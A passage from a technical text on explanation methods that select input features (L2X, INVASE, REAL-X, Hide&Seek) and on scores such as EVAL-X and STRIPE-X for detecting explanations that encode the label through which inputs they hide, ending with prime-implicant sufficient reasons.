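This result doesn't contradict the theorem about EVAL-X, which concerns log-probabilities computed from the true distribution. The score for a hundred words isn't obviously wrong either, because a hundred strongly positive words do predict a positive review. Hsia and colleagues object that the classifier may not have relied on those words, but EVAL-X only measures how well the words predict the label.

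### Measuring the encoded information

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure encoding separately and subtract it. They use mutual information to measure how much the selection indicator E_v reveals about the label y beyond the selected values. Their ENCODE-METER is

ENCODE-METER(e) = average over explanations (v, a) of I(E_v; y | x_v = a).

The average weights each explanation by how often the rule returns it. For each explanation, the mutual information is computed over every case with the same values, including those where the rule selected different inputs. The meter is zero exactly when the rule doesn't encode.

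For the marginal rule, take the explanation x1 = 1. Among all cases with x1 = 1, the rule selects x1 half the time. The probability that y = 1 is 0.9 when it does, 0.5 when it doesn't, and 0.7 overall. Learning whether the rule selected x1 reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.611 to an average of (0.325 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.509, a difference of 0.102. By symmetry, the rule's other explanations have the same value.

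STRIPE-X combines this with EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X(e) = EVAL-X(e) − α × ENCODE-METER(e).

Puli and colleagues set the weight α to 20 in all their experiments. With this weight, the marginal rule's score falls from −0.441 to −0.441 − 20 × 0.102, or about −2.48. The table gives exact scores for the five-input version, again calculated from the distribution.

| Rule | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X with α = 20 |
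|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and the copied input | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always x1 | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always x3 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Marginal | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Prediction-based | −0.441 | 0.224 | −4.91 |
| Position-based | −0.693 | 0.368 | −8.05 |

STRIPE-X also separates rules that EVAL-X scores equally. The marginal and prediction-based rules are both among the sixteen one-input rules that tie for the best EVAL-X score, −0.441, but the prediction-based rule encodes more than twice as much as the marginal rule. Across the sixteen, the meter ranges from 0.102, for the marginal rule, to 0.224.

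### Estimating the score from data

Outside toy examples, nobody knows these probabilities. The procedure that Puli and colleagues use in their experiments trains two models:

1. Run the rule on the data and list the selections it makes.
2. Train the EVAL-X model to predict the label from the values of each listed set of inputs. Use it to compute the EVAL-X score on test data.
3. Train a second model to predict which selection the rule made from the values in a set v. Give it the true label in one version of each example and a blank in the other, so that it learns the probability of a selection both with and without the label.
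4. For each test case, take the selected values and draw possible labels from the EVAL-X model. For each label drawn, compute the KL divergence between the second model's prediction with that label and its prediction with the blank.
5. Average these divergences to get the ENCODE-METER, multiply by α, and subtract the result from the EVAL-X score.

Step 4 draws labels even though the true labels are available, because the true labels would give the wrong answer. The mutual information concerns everyone with x1 = 1, of whom 70% have y = 1, but among those for whom the marginal rule selected x1, 90% have y = 1.

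Learning that y = 1 raises the probability that the rule selected x1 from 0.5 to 0.643, a divergence of 0.041. Learning that y = 0 lowers it to 0.167, a divergence of 0.243. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the correct 0.102, but weighting them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives only 0.062.

The second model has to be trained again for every rule, which takes a lot of computation when there are many rules to compare. As an alternative, Puli and colleagues describe using a generative model to fill in the missing inputs, given the selected values and a label. Running the rule on the completed cases shows how its selection varies with the label. The same generative model works for every rule, but it has to produce realistic inputs.

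### What a fixed penalty guarantees

According to Theorem 2 in the paper, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, there is a threshold α* such that STRIPE-X ranks the non-encoding explanation higher whenever α > α*. The proof shows that their scores fall on opposite sides of −H(y), the score for predicting without any inputs.

1. A non-encoding explanation pays no penalty, so its STRIPE-X score is its EVAL-X score. Its readers' forecasts are correct for the cases they describe, so they do at least as well as someone with no inputs. The score is therefore at least −H(y).
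2. An encoding explanation has an EVAL-X score of at most −H(y | x), the maximum for any explanation. This exceeds −H(y) by I(x; y), the information that all the inputs carry about the label.
3. If α times the ENCODE-METER is greater than I(x; y), the penalty more than cancels this advantage, and the score falls below −H(y).

The threshold for α in the proof is thus I(x; y) divided by the encoding explanation's meter, so α has to be larger for rules that encode less. For the marginal rule, the threshold is 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6.

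The theorem does not fully establish strong detection, which requires a single score that ranks every pair correctly, because it allows α to change from pair to pair. When there are finitely many possible rules, one of the encoding rules has the smallest meter, so a single large enough α works for every pair. But that α can be far above 20.

In the five-input switch example, α = 20 is too small to rank one encoding rule below always selecting x1. The rule returns the switch, x3, and the copied input, except when the noise inputs x4 and x5 are both 1. In that quarter of cases, it returns only the copied input. This rule encodes because when it returns x1 = 1 alone, the switch must be on. Its EVAL-X score is −0.354 and its meter is only 0.004, so its STRIPE-X score is −0.435, well above the −0.611 for always selecting x1. Reversing that order requires an α above 63. Each further coin flip that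 has to come up 1 before the rule omits the switch roughly quadruples the α required. If an input is continuous, a rule can omit the switch arbitrarily rarely, so no fixed α is enough.

With exact probabilities, a STRIPE-X score below −H(y) still proves that the rule encodes, whatever α is. For a fixed α, every rule with a meter above I(x; y) / α scores below −H(y). In the switch example with α = 20, that means any rule with a meter above 0.018. A rule that scores above −H(y) can also encode, so anyone who wants to know whether a rule encodes at all should look at the meter itself.

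### Should an uninformative explanation rank higher?

Strong detection also requires that an explanation selecting no inputs outrank the rule above, which names a sufficient pair three times out of four. Puli and colleagues rank encoding explanations last because these can mislead people about hidden inputs such as troponin, whereas an empty explanation is uninformative but not misleading.

That argument is persuasive for the position-based rule, whose selected values are worthless, but much weaker for a rule that hides the switch in a quarter of cases and otherwise shows everything relevant. Most clinicians would surely prefer that rule to being shown nothing. The requirement treats encoding as all or nothing, although the ENCODE-METER shows that it comes in degrees.

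STRIPE-X makes more sense for detecting encoding than for ranking explanations by usefulness. To choose between explanations, a user could apply its two parts separately, setting a tolerance for the ENCODE-METER and then comparing the EVAL-X scores of the rules that meet it.

### Tests on simulated data and images

Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on two simulated versions of the switch example. One uses the five fair bits described earlier. In the other, every input except the switch is normally distributed, and the probability that y = 1 rises smoothly with whichever of x1 and x2 the switch selects.

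The results matched the theory on both datasets. After ROAR removed the inputs selected by the marginal rule, the average log-probability was about −0.69, the same as after removing every input. EVAL-X scored the marginal rule at about −0.4, higher than the rule that always selects x1, which scored about −0.6. STRIPE-X scored the position-based, prediction-based and marginal rules below −0.69, and the rule that always selects x1 above it. Estimation is easy here because there are only five inputs and they are independent.

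The image test is harder. Each image has four patches. The two on the left are blue or red, and the two on the right each show a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the label comes from the upper animal, and if it is red, from the lower one. Puli and colleagues trained neural networks on 8,000 of these images and computed the scores on another 10,000.

The comparison covers five explanations. The optimal one selects a colour patch and the animal it points to, and the fixed one always selects the lower animal. The marginal rule selects the animal that the colour points to, without the colour. The position-based rule selects the upper or lower colour patch depending on which label is more likely, and the prediction-based rule selects the patch that best supports the prediction from the whole image. The last column of the table is the gap between the published EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores, divided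 by 20.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Implied ENCODE-METER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Fixed | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0 |
| Position-based | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.263 |
| Prediction-based | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.045 |
| Marginal | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.023 |

Higher is better for ROAR, EVAL-X and STRIPE-X. ROAR gives the marginal and prediction-based rules the same score as the optimal explanation. EVAL-X ranks the optimal explanation first but ranks both of those rules above the fixed explanation. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations, the optimal and the fixed, above all three encoding ones.

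### What estimation error does

STRIPE-X ranks the explanations correctly here, but the ENCODE-METER estimates behind it are far too low. Suppose the networks could always tell a cat from a dog. If the upper animal is a dog, the label is "dog" with probability 0.75. That probability rises to 1 if the marginal rule selected that patch, because the colour must be blue, and falls to 0.5 if it didn't. ENCODE-METER should therefore be 0.562 − (0 + 0.693) / 2, or about 0.22, but the published scores imply 0.023. For the position-based rule, it should be 0.693, but the scores imply 0.263.

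Part of the shortfall comes from the pictures, which are only 32 pixels across. The optimal explanation completely determines the label, so its EVAL-X score would be 0 if the networks recognised every animal. It scored −0.34, which is about what a network would score if it recognised animals about 89% of the time and its confidence matched its accuracy. Such a network would also score −0.61 on the fixed explanation, which matches the table. For that network, the marginal rule's meter should be about 0.10, so the low resolution explains only some of the error.

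The rest probably comes from the model that predicts the rule's selection. To detect the marginal rule's encoding, that model has to recognise the animal, compare it with the label, and infer the colour from whether they agree. Puli and colleagues also trained it with strong weight decay, which pulls a network towards simpler predictions and may have hidden some of the dependence.

Because the meter is this low, the result depends on α. The marginal rule scores −0.87, only 0.18 below the −0.69 line. Accurate estimates would put it at about −4.6 for networks that recognised every animal. With α = 10, the estimates that gave −0.87 would give −0.64, and the rule would pass. Puli and colleagues say that α = 20 ranked the known encoding explanations below the known non-encoding ones across their experiments, but someone with an unfamiliar explanation has no known answer to check α against.

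A larger α isn't a safe fix, because it also magnifies false alarms. The optimal explanation doesn't encode, but its meter was estimated at 0.002. That lowers its score by 0.04 at α = 20, but would lower it by 0.4 at α = 200, putting the best explanation in the table below the line.

Errors in the EVAL-X model can do even more damage. In the XOR example described earlier, a rule gets a perfect EVAL-X score of 0 by showing only x1 or x4, noise inputs from which a badly trained model predicts opposite labels with certainty. The ENCODE-METER can still detect the encoding if the selection model is accurate. The label determines which of the two inputs the rule shows, but without the label each is equally likely, so the meter is 0.693 and the STRIPE-X score falls to about −13.9. If the selection model has failed to learn this connection, the meter is zero and the rule keeps its perfect score.

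People can also look for such errors deliberately. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the EVAL-X model on the same film reviews, then searched each review for a word that made most of the copies predict the label to be encoded. With one word per review, EVAL-X accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 89.0% for the method itself. An evaluator that anyone can copy is therefore a poor basis for competition between methods, even if its score would be sound when estimated perfectly.

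No selection can score higher than the full set of inputs when the probabilities are right, so comparing the two scores is an easy way to check for estimation error. Puli and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on photographs of the retina in which short explanations scored higher than the full images, which can only come from such error.

### Checking against a known switch

STRIPE-X's designers also ran the tests described here. In 2026, Ellinson and colleagues instead used synthetic data in which they knew which inputs mattered. They report the share of relevant inputs a method finds, the share of irrelevant inputs it names, and switch accuracy, the percentage of cases in which it names the switch.

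They also worked out in advance how often a flawed method could omit the switch without predicting any worse. If a method replaces unselected inputs with zero and trains its selector and predictor together, the predictor can learn to treat a zero in the switch's place as one side of the switch. The selector can then omit the switch in every case on that side. Each side covers half the cases in their data, so such a method can omit the switch 50% of the time. INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

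INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the relevant inputs on the three datasets with a switch. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch wherever INVASE had left it out, the share rose to at least 99.8%, so almost every input INVASE had missed was the switch.

Switch accuracy needs no evaluator model and no α, so it avoids the estimation errors that affect STRIPE-X. But it works only where someone already knows the switch, which rules out most real data. It also doesn't measure encoding. In the switch example, a rule that always selects x3 would have a switch accuracy of 100%, even though x3 alone doesn't help predict the label. A rule that selects {x1, x2} for (1, 1, 1) would score lower, although that pair predicts the label as well as all three inputs do.

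## Learning to select inputs from data

Exhaustive search is impractical with hundreds of inputs, and it must be repeated for each case. Several methods instead train a neural network, called a selector, to choose the inputs. Training takes time, but each explanation then takes one pass through the network. Chen and colleagues contrast this with LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods that run the classifier thousands of times per case.

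Nobody knows in advance which inputs the selector should choose, so it learns from a second network, the predictor. The predictor receives the case with the unselected inputs hidden and returns probabilities for the label. Training adjusts the selector to raise the predictor's log-probability score while keeping the selection small.

This design has two difficulties. The first is that each input is either selected or hidden, so a small change to the selector's weights usually leaves the selection unchanged. Ordinary training adjusts weights by following the slope of the score, and here that slope is usually zero. The second is that a neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so each hidden input has to be replaced with something. Most methods use zero or a special symbol, which the predictor can learn to use as information.

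### L2X and a fixed number of inputs

L2X, published in 2018, trains both networks together to maximise

average of log p(y | x with the unselected inputs set to zero),

where p is the predictor's probability. The user sets the number of inputs, k.

Chen and colleagues get round the all-or-nothing problem with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each input i a probability p_i. Training adds random noise G_i to the logarithm of each probability and converts the results into weights:

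C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / sum over j of exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

The weights add up to 1. When the temperature τ is low, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so each draw almost selects a single input at random, but the weights still change smoothly with the selector's probabilities. L2X makes k such draws, keeps each input's largest weight across them, and multiplies the inputs by those weights. Two draws can land on the same input, so the predictor may receive fewer than k inputs during training. To explain a case, L2X skips the noise and returns the k inputs that the selector rates highest.

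Chen and colleagues tested their method on a classifier of film reviews, with k = 10 words. From those words alone, the classifier made the same prediction as before for over 90% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, compared with an earlier accuracy figure of 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. Chen and colleagues conclude that the words help people understand the classifier. But a prediction-based encoding rule could do just as well, whatever the classifier had relied on, so the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

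### INVASE and a charge for each input

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected inputs vary from case to case. Its selector assigns each input a probability and independently selects the input with that probability. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes the objective as minimizing the KL divergence between the prediction from all inputs and the prediction from the selected ones, plus a penalty for each selected input. This is the same per-input penalty λ as before, but with a trained predictor in place of the true probabilities.

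INVASE keeps the coin flips and learns by trial and error, with a method from reinforcement learning:

1. The selector draws a selection for a training case.
2. The predictor scores the true label using the selected values, and the method subtracts λ for each input.
3. A third network, the baseline, scores the same label using all the inputs, and the method subtracts that score too.
4. The selector's weights move in the direction that makes the drawn selection more likely, in proportion to the result. If the result is negative, they move the other way.

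Over many draws, selections with better results become more likely. According to *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024), the gap between the two networks' losses scales the selector's updates. The baseline doesn't change which selections training favors, because its score for a case is the same whatever the selector draws. Covert and colleagues say the baseline mainly reduces the randomness of the updates. The updates are still noisy, and INVASE is slow to train.

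### How a blank becomes a code

In both L2X and INVASE, the predictor trains on the inputs the selector chooses. The predictor can therefore learn what each pattern of blanks implies, and the selector can learn to send information through the pattern.

Suppose the selector in the switch example follows the marginal rule and shows only the copied input. A predictor trained on its output receives x1 with x2 and x3 blank only when x3 = 1, so for x1 = 1 it learns to give y = 1 a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7. The table compares the best possible scores, calculated from the stated distribution, for a predictor trained with the selector and for one that uses only the probability of the label given the selected values.

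| Selection | Average number of inputs | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor that uses values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and the copied input | 2 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| The copied input | 1 | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| Always x1 | 1 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| x3 if y = 1 is likelier, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | −0.325 | −0.693 |

The last rule gets the maximum score under joint training using the fewest inputs. The selector classifies the case itself, then signals the answer by showing an input or showing none, so the value of x3 doesn't affect the prediction.

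An example with a penalty of λ = 0.05 per input shown illustrates how training moves towards such codes. Take x = (1, 0, 1), where x3 is the switch. If the predictor uses only the values it is shown, {x1, x3} has an expected score of −0.325 − 0.10 = −0.425 and {x1} has −0.441 − 0.05 = −0.491, so training favours showing the switch. Once the predictor has learned to also use which inputs are blank, the score for {x1} rises to −0.325 − 0.05 = −0.375, and training favours hiding the switch.

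Jethani and colleagues prove a general version for labels that the inputs determine exactly. If there are no more possible labels than inputs, and the penalty rises with every input shown, the best jointly trained selector never shows more than one input. When labels are uncertain, each pattern of hidden inputs can encode a different set of probabilities. Ten inputs have 1,024 patterns, so a selector can convey quite fine distinctions even if the predictor ignores the inputs' values.

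They also prove a lemma about switches, the inputs that decide which branch of a tree determines the label. If each branch uses a different set of inputs, the displayed set identifies the branch, so a joint method can leave out the switches and predict just as well. The lemma is that the preferred solution excludes the switches, but the proof only compares this strategy with showing everything relevant. In the switch example, showing x3 or nothing uses fewer inputs than either strategy, and it sometimes selects the switch, though only as a signal.

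### When a method can hide the switch

Jethani and colleagues' result about trees requires each branch to use a different set of inputs. Ellinson and colleagues prove a result without that condition. In one of their examples, an ice cream seller makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. No other input reveals the temperature, but a joint method can still hide it on every warm day if the predictor learns that a blank means "warm".

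Their Theorem A.1 divides the possible values of an input x_i into cells, such as "below 25 °C" and "25 °C or above". It assumes that the label depends on x_i only through its cell, whatever the other inputs are. The intended loss is the average KL divergence between the label's true distribution and the prediction from the selected values, plus λ per selected input. They assume λ is small enough that the best selector under this loss shows every input that matters. The theorem states that replacing the unselected inputs with blanks changes which selector is best.

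The proof constructs a better solution for the loss with blanks:

1. Take the selector and predictor that minimise the intended loss. This selector always shows x_i.
2. Change the selector so that it hides x_i whenever the value falls in one chosen cell.
3. Change the predictor so that it reads a blank at x_i as "x_i is in that cell".
4. The predictions stay the same, because only the cell matters. The selector shows one input fewer in those cases, so the loss falls by λ times the probability of the cell.

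The blank can be a value in the input's range, such as zero. Zero works for a continuous input because a real value is almost never exactly zero. It also works if x3 is a bit, because when x3 = 0, the predictor receives the same vector whether or not the selector shows x3.

The switch example doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition, because x3 has no effect when x1 = x2, but the construction still works. If the rule that always shows x3 and the copied input is changed to hide x3 whenever it is 1, the predictor predicts just as well, and the average number of inputs shown falls from 2 to 1.5.

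Corollary A.2 uses the most probable cell in step 2. A method can then omit x_i at a rate equal to that cell's probability without predicting any worse. The rate is 50% for a switch that is equally likely to be on either side, and it would be a third with three equally likely cells. This particular trick can't omit x_i more often, because if x_i were hidden in two cells, a blank at x_i would no longer identify which one applied.

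But when each branch uses different inputs, the pattern of other blanks can identify the branch, so the method can omit the switch every time. Ellinson and colleagues note that training may never find the trick in their corollary, and that other tricks may hide the input more often. So a method may omit the switch more or less than 50% of the time.

### REAL-X and a predictor trained on random blanks

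Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X (2021) to stop the predictor from learning the selector's code. They train the predictor like the EVAL-X model, by hiding inputs at random, so the pattern of hidden inputs carries no information about the label. They train the selector against this predictor, with a penalty for each input it selects, but its choices never affect the predictor's weights. In effect, the selector maximises an estimate of the EVAL-X score minus the penalty.

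REAL-X uses REBAR gradients to handle the all-or-nothing problem. Like INVASE, it draws hard selections and learns from their results, but it also uses a smooth approximation like L2X's to reduce noise in the gradients. Training the predictor fully before the selector gave almost the same EVAL-X results as training both at once.

The main test used three datasets, usually called Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. Each has 11 normally distributed inputs, and the sign of x11 determines which group of the others affects the label. To check whether any improvement came from the separate predictor, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same gradient method and penalty for selecting inputs as REAL-X but trains its predictor together with the selector. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method selected x11, along with the approximate medians that Ellinson and colleagues later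 found across the same three datasets.

| Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 | Later test, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3 | 31.2 | 61.5 | 58 |
| INVASE | 41.1 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 51 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 | 24.5 | 27.2 | not tested |
| REAL-X | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide&Seek | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100 |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best evidence that joint training causes the omissions, because their optimisation is otherwise the same. INVASE's rate was 51% in the later test, close to the corollary's 50%, but below 50% on all three datasets in the earlier one. The results support leakage in general better than they support that particular trick.

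L2X's 58% is even weaker evidence. In the later test it had to name five of 11 inputs, so random choices would include the switch 45% of the time. On Syn4, L2X found 44% of the relevant inputs, and 65% of the inputs it named were irrelevant, which is about what random choices would give. With a million training cases instead of 10,000, L2X found 83% of the relevant inputs. INVASE still found 90%, as we would expect if its objective rather than a lack of data caused it to miss inputs.

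REAL-X also did better on images. For handwritten digits, replacing each method's own predictor with EVAL-X lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE, from 92.8% to 56.9% for BASE-X, and only from 93.8% to 86.7% for REAL-X. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none.

A further test used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X and BASE-X were 75.0% and 74.3% accurate with their own predictors, but under EVAL-X all three joint methods scored between 51.7% and 54.0%, little better than guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 images by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. But the radiologists judged medical usefulness, and a classifier might have relied on something else.

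A drawback of the separate predictor is that it has to handle every subset of inputs, including many that the selector will never choose. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE on all three synthetic datasets. On Syn4, 10.7% of its selected inputs were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

The usual way to choose λ is to pick the value that predicts best on held-out data. This can fail for joint methods, because a method that sends codes can predict well with the wrong inputs. Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE selected inputs well at λ = 0.1, the value from its original paper, but predicted best at 0.45 and 0.95, where its selections were worse.

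### Hide&Seek and random replacement

Hide&Seek, a method by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training, which lets the predictor concentrate on the subsets that the selector uses. It replaces a hidden input with a value drawn at random from that input's values in the training data, rather than with a fixed blank such as zero. If a hidden temperature is replaced with another day's temperature, for example, the predictor can't simply learn that a zero means "warm".

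It also avoids hard choices during training. The selector gives each input a mask m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = m × (the real value) + (1 − m) × (the random value).

This is smooth in m, so ordinary training works for both networks. The loss is the predictor's negative log-probability plus a penalty on the average mask. The penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which lets the networks learn to predict before the penalty pushes them to use fewer inputs. When the penalty grew linearly instead, Hide&Seek found 78% of the relevant inputs on average, compared with 98% for the squared schedule.

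After training, an input counts as selected if its mask is above 0.5. The explanation can therefore leave out inputs that still give the predictor some information. For example, if a normally distributed input has a mask of 0.4, the value that the predictor receives has a correlation of 0.55 with the real one.

The next table gives results on Syn4 to Syn6. The first number in each pair is the percentage of relevant inputs found, and the second is the percentage of selected inputs that were irrelevant. Run times cover training on 10,000 cases and explaining another 10,000.

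| Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 | 3 seconds |

Hide&Seek is the most accurate method here and almost the fastest. Its design doesn't explain all of the difference in speed, because INVASE ran for 10,000 passes through the data and Hide&Seek for 500. Hide&Seek's networks are also much smaller, with about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE.

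Hide&Seek's results were weaker with 100 inputs, 89 of them noise. It still beat INVASE on Syn4 and Syn5, but INVASE was clearly better on Syn6. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the inputs, improved its results on all three.

### Correlated credit data

Ellinson and colleagues also used the records of 30,000 credit card holders, including their bills and payments in consecutive months. They kept the real inputs but generated artificial labels with the formulas from the synthetic tests, so they knew which inputs mattered. Age served as the switch in Syn4 to Syn6. In Syn2, which has no switch, the same four inputs matter for every cardholder.

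| Labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

Hide&Seek found more of the relevant inputs than any other method on the three datasets with a switch, but about a third of the inputs it named were irrelevant, compared with 3% or 4% when the inputs were independent. On Syn2, which had no switch to hide, INVASE made no errors, while Hide&Seek missed a third of the relevant inputs.

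Part of this may come from how the methods are scored. If a label depends on April's bill and a method names May's, that counts as one miss and one false alarm, even if the two bills are almost the same. May's bill would predict the label almost as well, but an auditor who wanted to know which bill the label depended on would get the wrong answer.

Correlated inputs are also a problem for random replacement. Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently, so it can put a tiny bill between two large ones. A predictor that had learned how bills usually move together could detect the replacement and treat it as a blank. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is much harder to learn than the meaning of a zero. In a separate test with correlated, normally distributed inputs and one run per setting, Hide&Seek selected the switch in at least 99.4% of cases at every correlation up to 0.9. INVASE's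 rate varied from 6% to 84%.

### Does random replacement rule out leakage?

Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of their method, where each mask is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden inputs given the visible ones. They argue that the vector the predictor receives then has the same distribution as a real case, so the predictor can't detect which values are replacements.

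This is true if the method hides the same inputs every time, but not if the choice depends on the inputs' values. For example, given two independent fair bits, a selector might keep x1 if x1 = 1 and keep x2 otherwise. When x1 = 1, the predictor receives that 1. When x1 = 0, a coin flip replaces it, which gives a 1 half the time. The first bit the predictor receives is therefore 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, instead of 0.5 as for x1 itself.

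A changed distribution doesn't have to reveal anything about the label, but it can. Consider the version of the switch example with extra coin flips, and let the selector use x4, which is pure noise. It keeps x4 when its value matches the likelier label and replaces it otherwise. The value matches half the time, and the replacement matches in half of the remaining cases, so the predictor receives the likelier label with probability 0.75. The actual label equals the received value with probability

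0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

That is as informative as always showing x1, and the selector keeps x4 in only half the cases, so the code uses half as many inputs on average. This example meets every condition of the idealised version. The masks are 0 or 1, and because the inputs are independent, an ordinary coin flip is the correct replacement. The predictor only has to learn that x4 now predicts the label, and doesn't need to detect any replacements.

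Ellinson and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in their paper. They tried more careful replacement values, called knockoffs, which preserve the correlations between inputs. Swapping a fixed set of inputs for their knockoffs leaves the distribution unchanged, but they note that this no longer holds when the selector chooses the set from the data. The same objection applies to their own argument. In practice, knockoffs did slightly worse than independent draws.

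The partial masks used in training change the distribution too. If an input has a variance of 1 and its mask is 0.5, the mixture has a variance of 0.5, so the predictor could learn something about the mask from the spread of the values.

None of this shows that Hide&Seek sends codes in practice. On the synthetic datasets it almost always selected the switch and rarely selected noise, so a code like the one with x4 can't have been common there, at least among inputs with masks above 0.5. The evidence for the method therefore comes from these experiments, which don't show what happens on data where a code would save more.

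### Why REAL-X encodes when it can select only one input

REAL-X selected the switch in every case on Syn4 to Syn6. But when Puli and colleagues limited it to one input, it matched the marginal rule on at least 80% of the simulated cases. That rule uses the switch without showing it. REAL-X also matched the rule on all the cat and dog images, where it could select one of four patches.

These findings are consistent because a separate predictor prevents only one of two ways to encode. The predictor can't learn what a pattern of blanks means, but the selector still receives the whole case and can use the switch to find the input whose value, taken by itself, gives the best prediction.

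In the switch example, if REAL-X can select two inputs, including the switch improves the score, so training favors including it. If it can select only one, the marginal rule scores best. A penalty above 0.116 per input has the same effect as the one-input limit. On Syn4 to Syn6, Jethani and colleagues set no limit and chose penalties between 0.05 and 0.1 per input, low enough that including the switch still improves the score on those datasets.

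Jethani and colleagues say that REAL-X can't predict accurately from selections that leave out switch inputs, because its predictor never learns from the selector. The one-input case is a counterexample, because predictions that take the marginal rule's selections at face value are 90% accurate.

Poor training can't explain the simulated result either, because an exhaustive search produced it without a trained selector. The encoding therefore comes from REAL-X's objective, and more data or a better optimiser would only bring a trained selector closer to one of the encoding rules.

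Random replacement doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Hide&Seek could keep only one input in the switch example and replaced the others with coin flips. Under the marginal rule, the predictor would receive the copied input and a random bit, with nothing to show which was which. It could give a probability of 0.9 when the two agreed, but only 0.5 when they differed. Its average score would be −0.509, still better than the −0.611 for always keeping x1.

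Puli and colleagues suggest training a selector to maximise STRIPE-X instead, using trial-and-error updates like INVASE's. If the selector can show only one input and the penalty for encoding is large enough, the best selector for the switch example would always show x1 or always show x2, so its readers would predict the label less accurately. Allowing a second input would avoid that trade-off.

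## Smallest sufficient reasons for a fixed classifier

L2X, REAL-X and similar methods learn from samples, so they can't guarantee that the inputs they select are enough. Logic can guarantee this when the classifier is a fixed rule that always returns the same output for the same inputs. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that forces the classifier's output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does if we remove any one of them.

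Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, note that "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" are other names for a sufficient reason. (Abduction is reasoning back from an observation, here the output, to facts that would account for it.)

### The switch example as a fixed rule

Without its noise, the switch example becomes a classifier that outputs x1 if x3 = 1 and x2 otherwise. It outputs 1 only when (x1, x2, x3) is (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 0).

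No single value forces an output of 1. For example, x1 = 1 fails at (1, 0, 0), x2 = 1 fails at (0, 1, 1), x3 = 1 fails at (0, 0, 1) and x3 = 0 fails at (0, 0, 0). Two values leave one input free, so they cover two rows that differ only in that input, and both rows must output 1. Exactly three pairs of rows qualify:

- (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which share x1 = 1 and x3 = 1;
- (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which share x2 = 1 and x3 = 0;
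- (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which share x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.

These are the three prime implicants for output 1. Each of the four rows matches at least one pair, so no decision needs all three values. Swapping 0 and 1 for x1 and x2 gives the three for output 0.

The sufficient reasons are the same as the smallest sufficient sets for the noisy version. In that version, the probability that y = 1 is never above 0.9, so an average over several rows can equal 0.9 only if each row's probability is 0.9. The two approaches also agree for any classifier with fixed outputs if every combination of inputs can occur, because a probability of 1 allows no exceptions.

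Two sufficient reasons apply to (1, 1, 1). Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* defines the complete reason for a decision as the weakest condition that forces the output and uses only the case's own values, joined by "and" and "or". For (1, 1, 1), the complete reason is "x1 = 1, and either x2 = 1 or x3 = 1", which covers both sufficient reasons.

With numerical inputs, a case's own values can be more specific than the decision requires. Darwiche describes a decision tree that outputs "yes" for a person aged 42 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28. The tree's thresholds divide age and BMI into ranges, and the complete reason just repeats the ranges this person falls in, age 40 or over and BMI from 27 to 30. An explanation that can combine ranges gives a weaker condition for "yes": age at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or age at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

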